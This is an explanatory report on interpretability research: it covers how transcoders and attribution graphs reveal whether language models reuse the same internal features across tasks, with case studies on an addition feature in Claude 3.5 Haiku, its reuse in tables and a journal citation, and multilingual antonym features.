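# Feature reuse across prompts in language models: evidence from sparse features and attribution graphs

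## Features, attribution graphs and what counts as reuse

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that might come next. Training sets the network's internal weights automatically, so nobody writes down the procedure that leads from "36+59=" to "95". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such procedures from the network itself. Much of their recent work uses features, which are learned units extracted from a model's internal activity. Each feature is active on only a small share of inputs, and researchers can often name it.

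Some features are active in prompts that seem to have nothing in common. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that the model's addition circuitry also operates in contexts very different from a written sum. The model may have one addition procedure that it applies wherever a text calls for addition, but whether this evidence supports that conclusion depends on what a feature is and how strictly one defines "reuse".

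### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), its embedding, and then carries one running vector per token position through a stack of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write each layer as two additions, where x is the running vector:

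x′ = x + (outputs of the attention heads)

next x = x′ + MLP(x′)

Each block adds its output to the running vector, called the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

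Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes an attention pattern, which is a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones. It then adds in a linear transformation of the stream's contents at the positions with high weight. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks work within one position. An MLP computes the activity of many neurons from the stream, applies a nonlinear function to each, and adds a weighted combination of the results back to the stream.

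A typical neuron in a language model is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several things with no evident connection. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give superposition as one likely reason. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. This can work because most concepts are absent from most texts, so concepts that share neurons rarely occur together. Under superposition, a researcher who finds the same neuron active on two prompts learns very little about what the prompts share.

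### Dictionaries: from autoencoders to cross-layer transcoders

To get around superposition, researchers train a dictionary on the model's activations. The dictionary is a second, much simpler network whose hidden units are the features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a dictionary that learns to reconstruct the model's activations at one point from a few active features. A penalty during training pushes most features to zero on most inputs. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how active the feature is on a given input, and a decoder vector, which is the direction the feature contributes to the reconstruction.

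An SAE identifies the features present at one place in the network, but it does not directly show how an MLP turned one feature into another. An SAE feature is usually spread over many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the link between a feature before the MLP and a feature after it changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a feature for Polish surnames. A test on one prompt may show that this feature activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same or whether the Polish link would hold on other prompts, which is the information needed to study reuse.

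A transcoder supplies some of it by imitating the MLP block itself. It takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output:

feature activations: z = ReLU(E x + b)

predicted output: D z + c

E holds the encoder vectors and D the decoder vectors, b and c are constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the squared error of the prediction plus a penalty on the total activation. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same position is then the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt. To check whether the new training target made features harder to interpret, Dunefsky and colleagues blindly rated features from one layer of the model Pythia-410M. They found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38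 of 50 SAE features. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined SAEs and transcoders for a similar purpose.

Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea to the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ:

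a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations there, and ŷ(ℓ) is the CLT's reconstruction of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Every feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. All layers are trained together to minimize the summed reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty.

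The extra decoders are there because models often repeat or amplify the same information across many layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that with one transcoder per layer, each layer tends to learn its own version of the feature, so one computation appears as several nodes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features when they used per-layer transcoders. The CLT collapsed this path into features at layer 1, but the resulting causal structure differs from the model's own. The choice of dictionary therefore affects any count of shared features, because one shared concept can be counted as a single unit or as half a dozen.

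Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. It is an approximation, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. They also trained CLTs on a small 18-layer research model. When the largest of these replaced all the model's MLPs, the top prediction matched the original model's on half of the test set after they removed the easy tokens.

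### Building an attribution graph

A stand-in that disagrees with the original half the time is a weak basis for explaining any particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model, and draw the attribution graph from that. Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin", at 98 percent probability. The model might get there in two steps, as a person would, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

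To build the graph, researchers run the original model on the prompt and substitute CLT features for its MLPs. They then freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators (the numbers by which the model rescales the stream before each block) at their values from that run. This makes the effect of one feature on the input of another linear. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can show what the heads carried from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why they attended to "Dallas". Later work has begun to add attention to the graphs, including a follow-up on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread and the OpenMOSS team's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, presented in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.

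The researchers then add error nodes, which supply the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction at every layer and position. With these added, the local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly on this prompt. Because the error nodes guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two models reach "Austin" by the same mechanism. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model that needs to be tested separately.

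The nodes of the graph are the token embeddings, the active features at each position, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the value

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source feature's activation and w(s→t) is the weight between the two, summed over every linear route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Dallas feature has activation 5 and its weight to a Texas feature is 0.4. The edge is 2.0. If a "state" feature adds 0.5 and an error node subtracts 0.3, the Texas feature's total input is 2.2, and the feature is active if 2.2 exceeds its threshold. The edges into a feature always add up to its input in this way, whichever kind of transcoder supplies the nodes; *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same sum with per-layer transcoders to models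 that process images as well as text.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the algorithm prunes it. It scores each node by its influence on the output through direct and indirect paths, then keeps the nodes that together account for about 80 percent of that influence. This typically removes nine nodes in ten. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, and the choice greatly affects the size of the graph. On one acronym prompt, keeping 95 percent of the influence leaves 236 nodes, 80 percent leaves 55, and 70 percent leaves 27. A feature missing from a pruned graph may still have been active on the prompt, so comparing two pruned graphs can miss features that the prompts share.

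Finally, the researchers group what remains into supernodes by hand. On the Dallas prompt, the "capital" supernode contains four features that respond most strongly to the exact word, another that is also active on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong, and a multilingual one that responds to the word in Turkish, Hindi, Indonesian and other languages. The "Texas" supernode combines features for various Texas-related contexts, none specific to one city. One feature in the "say Austin" supernode is active on landmarks in central Texas, and Lindsey and colleagues placed it there because the token it promotes most is "Austin". These groupings are judgements about what matters on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering and found that no method covered all the groupings they needed, though *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025)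 has since proposed a method that reduces the manual work.

### What the Dallas graph shows

In the finished graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, with some contribution from "state". In parallel, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both paths raise the probability of "Austin", directly and through "say Austin" features. Another edge, the memorised shortcut, runs directly from Dallas to "say Austin".

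To test whether the original model works this way, Lindsey and colleagues set a group of its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity and measured the effects. Inhibiting the Dallas group shut down the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely intact. The model then named capitals of the wrong states, with Albany at 34 percent and Sacramento at 33 percent.

They then identified a group of California features on a second prompt, which had Oakland in place of Dallas. When they inhibited the Texas group on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California group, the model answered "Sacramento". They repeated the procedure with features from four more prompts, each time inhibiting the Texas group at a factor of −2.

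| City in the donor prompt | Features switched on | Strength | Top completion on the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | +2 | Sacramento, 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | +2 | Atlanta, 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | +8 | Victoria, 92% |
| Shanghai | China | +8 | Beijing, 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | +8 | Constantinople, 93% |

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), written for general readers, concludes that the model combines independent facts rather than reciting a stored answer. The swap is good evidence that the model combines facts, but ruling out a stored answer goes a little far, since the research paper describes the two-step route and the shortcut as coexisting. In the table, swapping in another U.S. state worked at a strength of +2, whereas a province, a country and an empire needed four times as much. Lindsey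 and colleagues suggest that these may fit less naturally into the circuit. The mechanism that carries out the step from place to capital seems to be general, but it does not work equally well for all places.

### Components or features

Before dictionaries of this kind existed, researchers mostly described circuits in terms of components, meaning whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and many still do. Components have the advantage of being parts of the model itself, so researchers can study them without a second network that introduces its own errors. Ameisen and colleagues grant that this approach has identified interesting roles for components in specific behaviours, but they prefer features because "large components play a multitude of unrelated roles across the data distribution".

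This objection matters a lot for reuse. If a head does twenty unrelated things, two tasks may both use it but for different things. Two tasks can also share heads by chance. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many circuit studies use, has 144 attention heads. Two unrelated tasks that each drew 20 of them at random would share nearly three on average. Two tokens that each drew 235 features at random from 30 million would share about 0.002 on average. Some real features are much more common than others (some are active on every prompt of a broad type, such as arithmetic problems), so the overlap expected by chance is higher than this, but a shared feature is still much less likely than a shared head to be a coincidence.

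The absence of sharing is harder to interpret with features because a large dictionary can divide one general feature into several narrow ones. Two prompts may then use different narrow features even though the model represents the same thing in both.

### Three claims under one word

"The model reuses this feature" can mean at least three things, each stronger than the one before. This ranking is the report's own, not taken from the papers above, which tend to switch between these meanings depending on what their evidence supports.

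The weakest claim of reuse is that the same feature is active on both prompts. This is easy to check by running both prompts through the dictionary and comparing the lists of active features. The usual summary is the Jaccard index, the number of features the two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. It measures only shared activity. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature active on "Michael Jordan" that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". A text about basketball and a text about corporate mergers could therefore share a feature, but this would not show that the model was reusing knowledge of basketball.

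A stronger claim is that the feature causally affects both answers. An attribution graph for each prompt can suggest this, but establishing it requires intervening on each prompt. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next is linear by design, so inhibiting the first is nearly bound to weaken the second. Effects further downstream are more informative, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

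The strongest claim of reuse is that the feature plays the same role in both prompts, which a causal effect on both answers does not guarantee. When the 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features are active on the word "Digital", and they matter there only because they indicate that the word begins with D. In a sentence about cameras, the same features would presumably matter for what the word means, so they would affect both outputs but play a different role in each. A feature's decoder vectors are the same on every prompt, so what it writes into the residual stream differs only in strength. Its role depends on which later features respond to that output, which varies with the attention patterns and the other active features.

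To show that a feature does the same job in different prompts, a researcher therefore has to specify the job and predict what happens when its input changes. The swap on the Dallas prompt is such a test. If the later steps turn a state into its capital, then supplying California should give Sacramento, and it did. Inhibition alone could not have shown this, because an answer can disappear for many reasons. But all five swaps used the same sentence about capitals, so they show only that one step accepts many inputs. To claim that a feature does the same job in a written sum and in a list of citations, a researcher would need to change the numbers in each and find that the answers match the new sums.

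## A case study: one addition feature in sums, tables and citation years

Ameisen and colleagues found the feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 in an attribution graph tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. (Haiku doesn't need the word "calc:", but the 18-layer research model does much better with it.) Addition is one of the simplest things that language models do well. There are also few enough two-digit sums to run them all, so researchers can find out exactly when a feature is active instead of guessing from a handful of examples.

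### Operand plots

Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums a + b, with a and b each from 0 to 99, and recorded how active each feature was at the "=" sign, where the model predicts the answer. An operand plot shows one feature's activity as a 100-by-100 grid, with a along one side, b along the other, and each cell coloured by how active the feature was on that sum. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier studied individual neurons in a similar way.

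The pattern on the grid shows what the feature responds to:

- Evenly spaced stripes parallel to one side mean that only one of the two numbers matters, and only its last digit.
- A broad diagonal band means that the sum has roughly a certain size.
- Thin diagonal lines, ten cells apart, mean that the sum ends in a certain digit.
- A lattice of separate points means that both numbers need particular last digits. The 6-and-9 feature is of this kind.

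A 6-and-9 feature is easy to confuse with a "sum ends in 5" feature. Of the 10,000 sums, 1,000 end in 5. In 200 of these, one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. In the remaining 800, the last digits are 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, or 7 and 8. A 6-and-9 feature is active on the 200 and inactive on the 800, while a "sum ends in 5" feature is active on all 1,000. The difference is hard to see in ordinary text, because the next number ends in 5 either way. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled features from text examples alone, they mistook a 6-and-9 feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature.

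### From 36+59 to 95

Several paths run through the graph in parallel. On the least precise path, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds a lookup feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. The ones-digit path starts from features for the last digits of the two numbers. These lead to features for adding a number with that ending, then to the 6-and-9 lookup feature and a feature for sums that end in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a path of intermediate precision. The paths meet in a feature for sums ending in 95 and in the output.

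Haiku needs both the rough path and the ones-digit path to get the answer. "Near 92" leaves perhaps ten candidates, and "ends in 5" leaves 85, 95, 105 and so on. Only 95 fits both, as long as the rough estimate is off by less than about five. Someone who learned column addition would add 6 and 9 to get 15 and carry the 1, and Haiku outputs the same explanation when Lindsey and colleagues ask how it got the answer. But the graph shows a different procedure, in which the choice between 85 and 95 depends on the rough path instead of a carried 1.

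That exchange also provides modest first evidence of reuse. The chat began with the question "What is 36+59?" and an instruction to answer in one word. Lindsey and colleagues computed a graph for the model's reply and found the same input, add, lookup and sum features as for the bare sum.

To check the graph against the original model, Ameisen and colleagues inhibited one group of features at a time. Inhibiting the features for either last digit suppressed the whole ones-digit path, including the 6-and-9 feature, and left the rough path mostly intact. Inhibiting the rough features for the two numbers did the reverse, so the two paths are largely separate in the model as well as in the graph.

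The changed answers are harder to interpret. With the "ends in 6" features inhibited, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the 9 in the tens place and added the remaining 9 to itself to get a number ending in 8. The same pattern would give 92 (from 6 plus 6) with the "ends in 9" features inhibited, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns. When they inhibited the 6-and-9 feature itself, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers, roughly as expected if the model still had an estimate of the sum's size but had lost the last digit.

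### Why there is a lookup step

It may seem odd that the model has a feature for 6 and 9 in particular when it could go straight from the two numbers to "the sum ends in 5". Ameisen and colleagues show that a single feature cannot make that jump. The input to a CLT feature, which has to exceed a threshold, is a sum in which each number has its own part:

input(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

Here u(a) is what the first number contributes, v(b) is what the second contributes, and c is a constant. A general "sum is 5" feature would have to be active on both 1+4 and 2+3. Adding the inputs for these two sums gives

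input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) + 2c = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

The inputs for 1+3 and 2+4 are made up of the same four contributions as the inputs for 1+4 and 2+3. If 1+4 and 2+3 both exceed the threshold, the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4 add up to more than twice the threshold, so at least one of them exceeds it too. The feature is then also active on a sum of 4 or a sum of 6, whatever the weights. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It also applies to last digits. A feature that takes its input directly from the two numbers and is active on 6+9 and 7+8 must also be active on 6+8 or 7+9.

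A lookup feature avoids the problem because it has to recognise only one combination. In an invented example, a first number ending in 6 contributes 1, a second number ending in 9 contributes 1, everything else contributes 0, and the threshold is 1.5. The feature is then active only when both endings are present. A later feature for sums ending in 5 can add up the outputs of several lookup features, any one of which is enough to activate it. Ameisen and colleagues examined the weights between features and found that features for "a number ending in 5" receive input from the 6-and-9 feature, a 7-and-8 feature and others like them.

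The constraint also applies to the 6-and-9 feature. Lindsey and colleagues say it responds to the two endings in either order. But if it took its input directly from the two numbers and was active on both 6+9 and 9+6, it would also have to be active on 6+6 or 9+9. So either the feature's response is messier than its label, or earlier features do some of the combining. The features for adding a number that ends in 9 could do this, since they come between the digits and the lookup feature in the graph.

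### The feature in tables

Lindsey and colleagues discovered the feature's wider use while reading passages from public datasets on which the feature is active. Many of these passages are not written sums. In them, they report, there is often reason to expect the next token to end in 5 because it is the sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.

One passage is a badly scanned table of astronomical measurements in which each row gives a start time and an end time. The last row starts at 20 hours and 6.45 minutes, and the feature is most active where the model has to predict the minute at which the measurement ends. The table doesn't list durations, but subtracting the start times from the end times gives 38.30, 38.45, 38.59 and 38.74 minutes for the previous four rows. Adding about 39 to 6 gives 45, and the last row does end at minute 45.34.

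The model could also have reached 45 by adding 30 to 15. The previous row ends at minute 15, and the gaps between successive end times have been growing towards 30 minutes. A researcher couldn't tell from the output alone which calculation the model had done, but the active 6-and-9 feature points to the first calculation, since 15 plus 30 would require a different lookup feature. Lindsey and colleagues report no intervention on this passage to confirm this.

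Another passage is a business table with a cost column that runs $8,970, $8,970, $17,940, $26,880, $35,820. Lindsey and colleagues describe the last entry as $8,970 more than the one before. But the printed increase is $8,940, the same as the previous increase, and adding $8,970 to $26,880 would give $35,850. Costs in the first three rows are 30 percent of revenue, and at that rate the last entry should be $35,880.

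This makes little difference for the feature. All three candidates begin with 35, and adding 6 and 9 would help the model get those digits, because 26 thousand plus roughly 9 thousand is 35 thousand. The example can still illustrate addition with rounded thousands, but it can't show that the model adds exactly 8,970 or how it gets the last three digits.

### The *Polymer* citation

The most surprising passage comes from a text about polymer fibres, where the model has to predict the year in the citation "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995". The citation lists the journal, volume, page and year. If a journal publishes one volume a year, a volume's year is its number plus the year before the journal began. *Polymer* began in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. According to Lindsey and colleagues, citations like this are fairly common among the passages that activate the feature. The feature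 is active when the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal began ends in 9.

In all three passages the 6 is in the text, as minute 6, 26 thousand or volume 36, but the model would have to infer the 9 from a run of durations, get it by rounding 8,970, or recall when a journal began. If the feature has the same function here as in a sum, it must respond to quantities that the model has computed or recalled, as well as to digits in the prompt.

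Lindsey and colleagues tested this for the citation. In its attribution graph they found five features that also appear in the graphs of plain sums, and they used the operand plots to show what each does. These are the same dictionary features, so the comparison doesn't rest on similar labels. The five combine with two groups of features specific to journals, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in a year ending in 0. The founding year therefore enters the calculation much as 59 does in the plain sum, once as a rough size and once as an exact last digit. The lookup feature needs the 9 of 1959, but the journal features represent the 0 of 1960, so the model has to allow for the one-year difference somewhere.

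They then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the 6-and-9 feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it weakened the later sum and output features enough to change the prediction. Replacing it with the lookup feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The addition hypothesis predicts a final digit of 8, since 9 plus 9 is 18.

As on the Dallas prompt, the replacement is much better evidence than the suppression. The hypothesis predicted an 8, whereas damage that merely scrambled the last digit would produce one about one time in nine. The rest of the year also stayed the same, as expected if another path supplies the approximate date. But this is one swap in one citation, and it tests only the step from the lookup feature to the year. The evidence for the earlier step, from the journal's name and volume number to the lookup feature,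 comes from the graph.

### How much the examples establish

The evidence differs a good deal from one text to another:

| Text | Addition | Number predicted | Evidence that the feature is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "calc: 36+59=" | 36 + 59 | 95 | Attribution graph and interventions |
| "What is 36+59?" in a chat | 36 + 59 | 95 | Attribution graph |
| Astronomical table | minute 6 + about 39 | 45 | Activity only |
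| Cost column | 26 thousand + about 9 thousand | 35 thousand | Activity only |
| *Polymer* citation | 1959 + 36 | 1995 | Attribution graph and interventions |

For the two tables, the published evidence supports only the weakest claim of reuse, that the same feature is active. The explanations involving minutes and thousands are plausible, but Lindsey and colleagues found them by looking for a 6 and a 9 after seeing that the feature was active, and a pair that fits is fairly easy to find in a table full of numbers. An intervention like the one on the citation would show whether each explanation is correct. In the astronomical table, replacing the 6-and-9 feature with the 9-and-9 feature should change the predicted minute from 45 to 48.

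Lindsey and colleagues say that there is "often" a reason to expect a 5 when the feature is active, but they don't say how often. They started from passages on which the feature was active, so their examples can't show whether it sometimes stays inactive when a text calls for adding 6 and 9. The model might use other lookup features for the same pair of digits in some contexts. The examples show that the model can use one feature in very different texts, but not what share of its everyday addition uses that feature.

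The larger gap concerns what happens before the addition. In the astronomical table, the model has to find the start time in the current row, work out a typical duration from earlier rows, and ignore dozens of other numbers. For the citation, it has to recognise that 36 is a volume number and connect it with a founding date that the text never mentions. Lindsey and colleagues don't explain how the model decides that addition is appropriate and what to add, and leave that question to future work. Attribution graphs with frozen attention patterns are poorly suited to answering it, because choosing the right numbers from a long table depends largely on where the attention heads attend. The model's use of the sum also varies across prompts. In an expression such as (4 + 5) * 3, the sum is only an intermediate step.

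### The remark about scale

In their discussion, Lindsey and colleagues call this reuse an abstraction "that appears to have emerged with model scale". The published addition experiments don't test whether it emerged with scale. Finding a smaller model that has addition features but uses them outside sums less than the larger model does, or not at all, would support the claim.

Ameisen and colleagues compare Haiku with their 18-layer model only on plain sums. The smaller model has similar families of addition features, though they respond less precisely, and it gets 98.6 percent of the sums right, compared with Haiku's 100 percent. It therefore has the features that reuse would require, but Ameisen and colleagues don't report whether the same features are active when the model reads a citation or a table. If the two models did differ in this, size would be only one possible reason, because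 Haiku has been finetuned and the smaller model has only been pretrained.

Lindsey and colleagues did measure generality in two models in their work on languages, and found that Haiku shares more features across translations than a smaller model does. The remark about addition may be an extrapolation from that result. It is a reasonable guess, and anyone with access to both models could check it fairly easily.

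### Open models

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Haiku because Anthropic has not released its weights. They can look for the same behaviour in open models, but the results so far cover only parts of the finding. A limited search of research preprints found no study that follows a 6-and-9 feature from plain sums into tables or citations. The search did not include forums or the thousands of graphs that users have made on Neuronpedia, so an informal replication may exist.

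In a Neuronpedia post, Lindsey, Ameisen and researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire AI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere describe early replications of the graph method on small open models. Several other findings carried over. Gemma-2-2B, for example, also has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Their examples do not include addition outside arithmetic, but they note that transcoder graphs of plain addition contain lookup features.

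In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the plain-sum part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's MLP neurons instead of dictionary features. They gave the model the same 10,000 sums, phrased as instructions. For each neuron, they measured how well its contribution to the answer separates sums with a given last digit from all other sums, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and both 0 and 1 are perfect separation. For every last digit from 0 to 9, they found a neuron that scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. They also found neurons for the sum's tens digit and for whether the sum is odd or even.

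The list of arithmetic features doesn't include lookup neurons. One hint of wider use comes from a neuron that tracks sums ending in 7. Its automatically generated description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about presidents and historical timelines. But the model can predict that a year ends in 7 without adding anything, so the description alone doesn't show that the neuron takes part in addition in those texts.

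Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report the closest parallel to the Haiku result in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked the base version of Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?", as well as questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. For the August question, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in a plain sum, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does this rather than count round a circle, even though months repeat every twelve and the model represents them in a circle.

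To show this, Feucht and colleagues searched for a small part of the residual stream that carries the result of each task, then copied its contents from one prompt to another. Copying from "6+8=" into any question about months should make the model answer February. At layer 18, this produced the predicted month about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention. For weekdays and hours, it worked at least 40 percent of the time. Copying from month questions into plain sums gave the predicted number in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high (such as 114 instead of 14), and never made the model answer with a month.

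The transfers also distinguish 9 from 21, although both mean September, so the model must have computed the sum before converting it. Some of the model's wrong answers show the same thing. It fails when asked for the month twenty months after October. But when Feucht and colleagues copied the internal result of such failed questions into a plain sum, the model gave the right total in 63 percent of cases. It could add 20 and 10 but had trouble turning 30 into a month.

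Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in the MLP at layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer's neurons. When Feucht and colleagues set these to zero, accuracy on plain sums fell from 95 to 24 percent. When they instead set all the other neurons in that MLP to zero, accuracy fell only to 86 percent. By the same selection rule, 16 neurons matter for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these are among the 28, except for one of the hours neurons.

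This is stronger evidence of a shared role than the single swap in the *Polymer* citation, because Feucht and colleagues changed the numbers across many prompts and checked the answers against the new sums. But the study is narrower, because every prompt is a short question that plainly calls for adding an offset. It doesn't address addition that a model performs without being asked in the middle of a table or a reference list, and it covers only one model.

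Llama's units also differ from Haiku's. Its addition neurons respond periodically, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with period 10 responds the same way to 06:00 and 16:00, and several neurons with the same period together indicate the sum. The difference may come partly from the architecture. Each of these neurons multiplies two separate sums of its inputs, and the parallelogram constraint holds only for units that apply a threshold to a single sum. Llama's neurons could therefore combine two numbers without the kind of lookup step a CLT needs.

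*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) identifies 87 transcoder features for addition at the same layer of this model. Ablating all of them lowers accuracy on plain sums to 30.6 percent, close to the 23.6 percent after zeroing the 28 neurons. Most of the 87 features closely match single neurons. The paper's case study also concerns plain addition. Because the transcoders are public, researchers could test the features on citations and scanned tables, and then repeat the swap that turned 1995 into 1998.

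## Case studies and activation counts in languages and grammar

Addition could be a special case, because it relies on a small table of facts that appear constantly in training data. Comparing languages is a broader test of feature reuse. A text and its translation have the same meaning but may share no tokens, so a feature active on both is probably responding to more than the words.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

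Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt *The opposite of "small" is "* and its French and Chinese equivalents. The model answers with a word for "large" in the language of the prompt. They use the attribution graphs to divide the task into three parts: an operation (finding an antonym), an operand ("small") and an output language. The features for the operation and the operand are multilingual. Each graph also has features for its own language, such as one for an opening quotation mark in French text, and these help the model choose "grand" over "large".

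Two counts support the claim that the graphs share features. Of the 27 features in the multilingual supernodes, 20 are active on all three prompts, but only 10 appear in all three pruned graphs.

The counts differ because pruning removes active features that have little influence on the answer. Ten of the 27 features are active on all three prompts but missing from at least one pruned graph. Some of them may do nothing useful on the prompts where they were pruned, while others may fall just short of the cutoff.

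The count of 20 out of 27 therefore measures shared activity, while 10 out of 27 comes closer to measuring shared influence. Lindsey and colleagues counted only features in groups they had already judged to be multilingual, so neither figure measures what proportion of the whole computation the three languages share.

### Swapping the operation, the operand and the language

Lindsey and colleagues then replaced each part of the computation in turn. To change the operation, they took a group of synonym features from the English prompt *A synonym of "small" is "*. In the middle layers, at the end of each original prompt, they inhibited the antonym features and switched on the synonym features. The model then gave a synonym of "small", in French for the French prompt and in Chinese for the Chinese one.

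The second swap changed the operand. At the word "small", it replaced early features representing the word's connection to size with features for heat from an English prompt about "hot". The model then gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. The third swap replaced the features in the first few layers that indicate which language the text is in, and the model gave the same answer in the new language.

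The first two swaps are good evidence of a shared role because the replacement features came from English prompts. If the synonym features simply promoted an English word such as "little", the model would have completed the French prompt in English. It answered with a French synonym, so the swapped features changed the operation while other features determined the language.

The operation swap, however, needed an unnaturally strong intervention, much stronger than the one that replaced Texas with California. Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their activity on the synonym prompt, and the answer began to change at about four times. This crossover point was similar in all three languages, so the extra strength doesn't seem to be needed because a feature is being moved from English into French or Chinese. The dictionary may have captured only part of what represents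 "synonym", or the model may have other routes to the antonym that the injected features have to overcome. In either case, the swap shows what these features do when pushed well beyond their normal range.

The graphs also don't show how "small" becomes "large", because the antonym features act partly by changing where attention heads attend, and the graphs hold attention patterns fixed. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) reexamined the French prompt by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. They found that a limited set of heads performs the step from small to large, and that "opposite" features at the end of the prompt help direct those heads. When they inhibited the "opposite" features, the model began to predict "petit"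 or near-synonyms such as "faible". They tested only French, so the result doesn't show whether the same heads perform this step in English and Chinese.

### Overlap between translated paragraphs

Three short prompts are too few to show how common multilingual features are, so Lindsey and colleagues collected paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each version, they recorded every feature that was active at least once. They then calculated the intersection over union of these feature sets for each pair of languages at each layer, and compared it with the figure for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. The comparison is necessary because some features are active on almost any text.

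Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly language-specific, while those in the middle were more often shared across languages. This fits the idea that early layers assemble tokens into words and late layers turn meanings back into tokens. Haiku had more overlap between languages than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two languages that use the Latin alphabet. Anthropic reports that Haiku's overall proportion of shared features was more than twice the smaller model's. But the comparison covers only two models, each with its own dictionary, so size may not be the only cause.

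Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, had more control over training. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20 and 90 percent of the data, and then trained a CLT for each model. They scored each feature by how evenly it is active across the five languages:

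H(f) = − Σ p(l) log p(l)

Here p(l) is the share of the feature's active text sequences that are in language l. After rescaling, a feature active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

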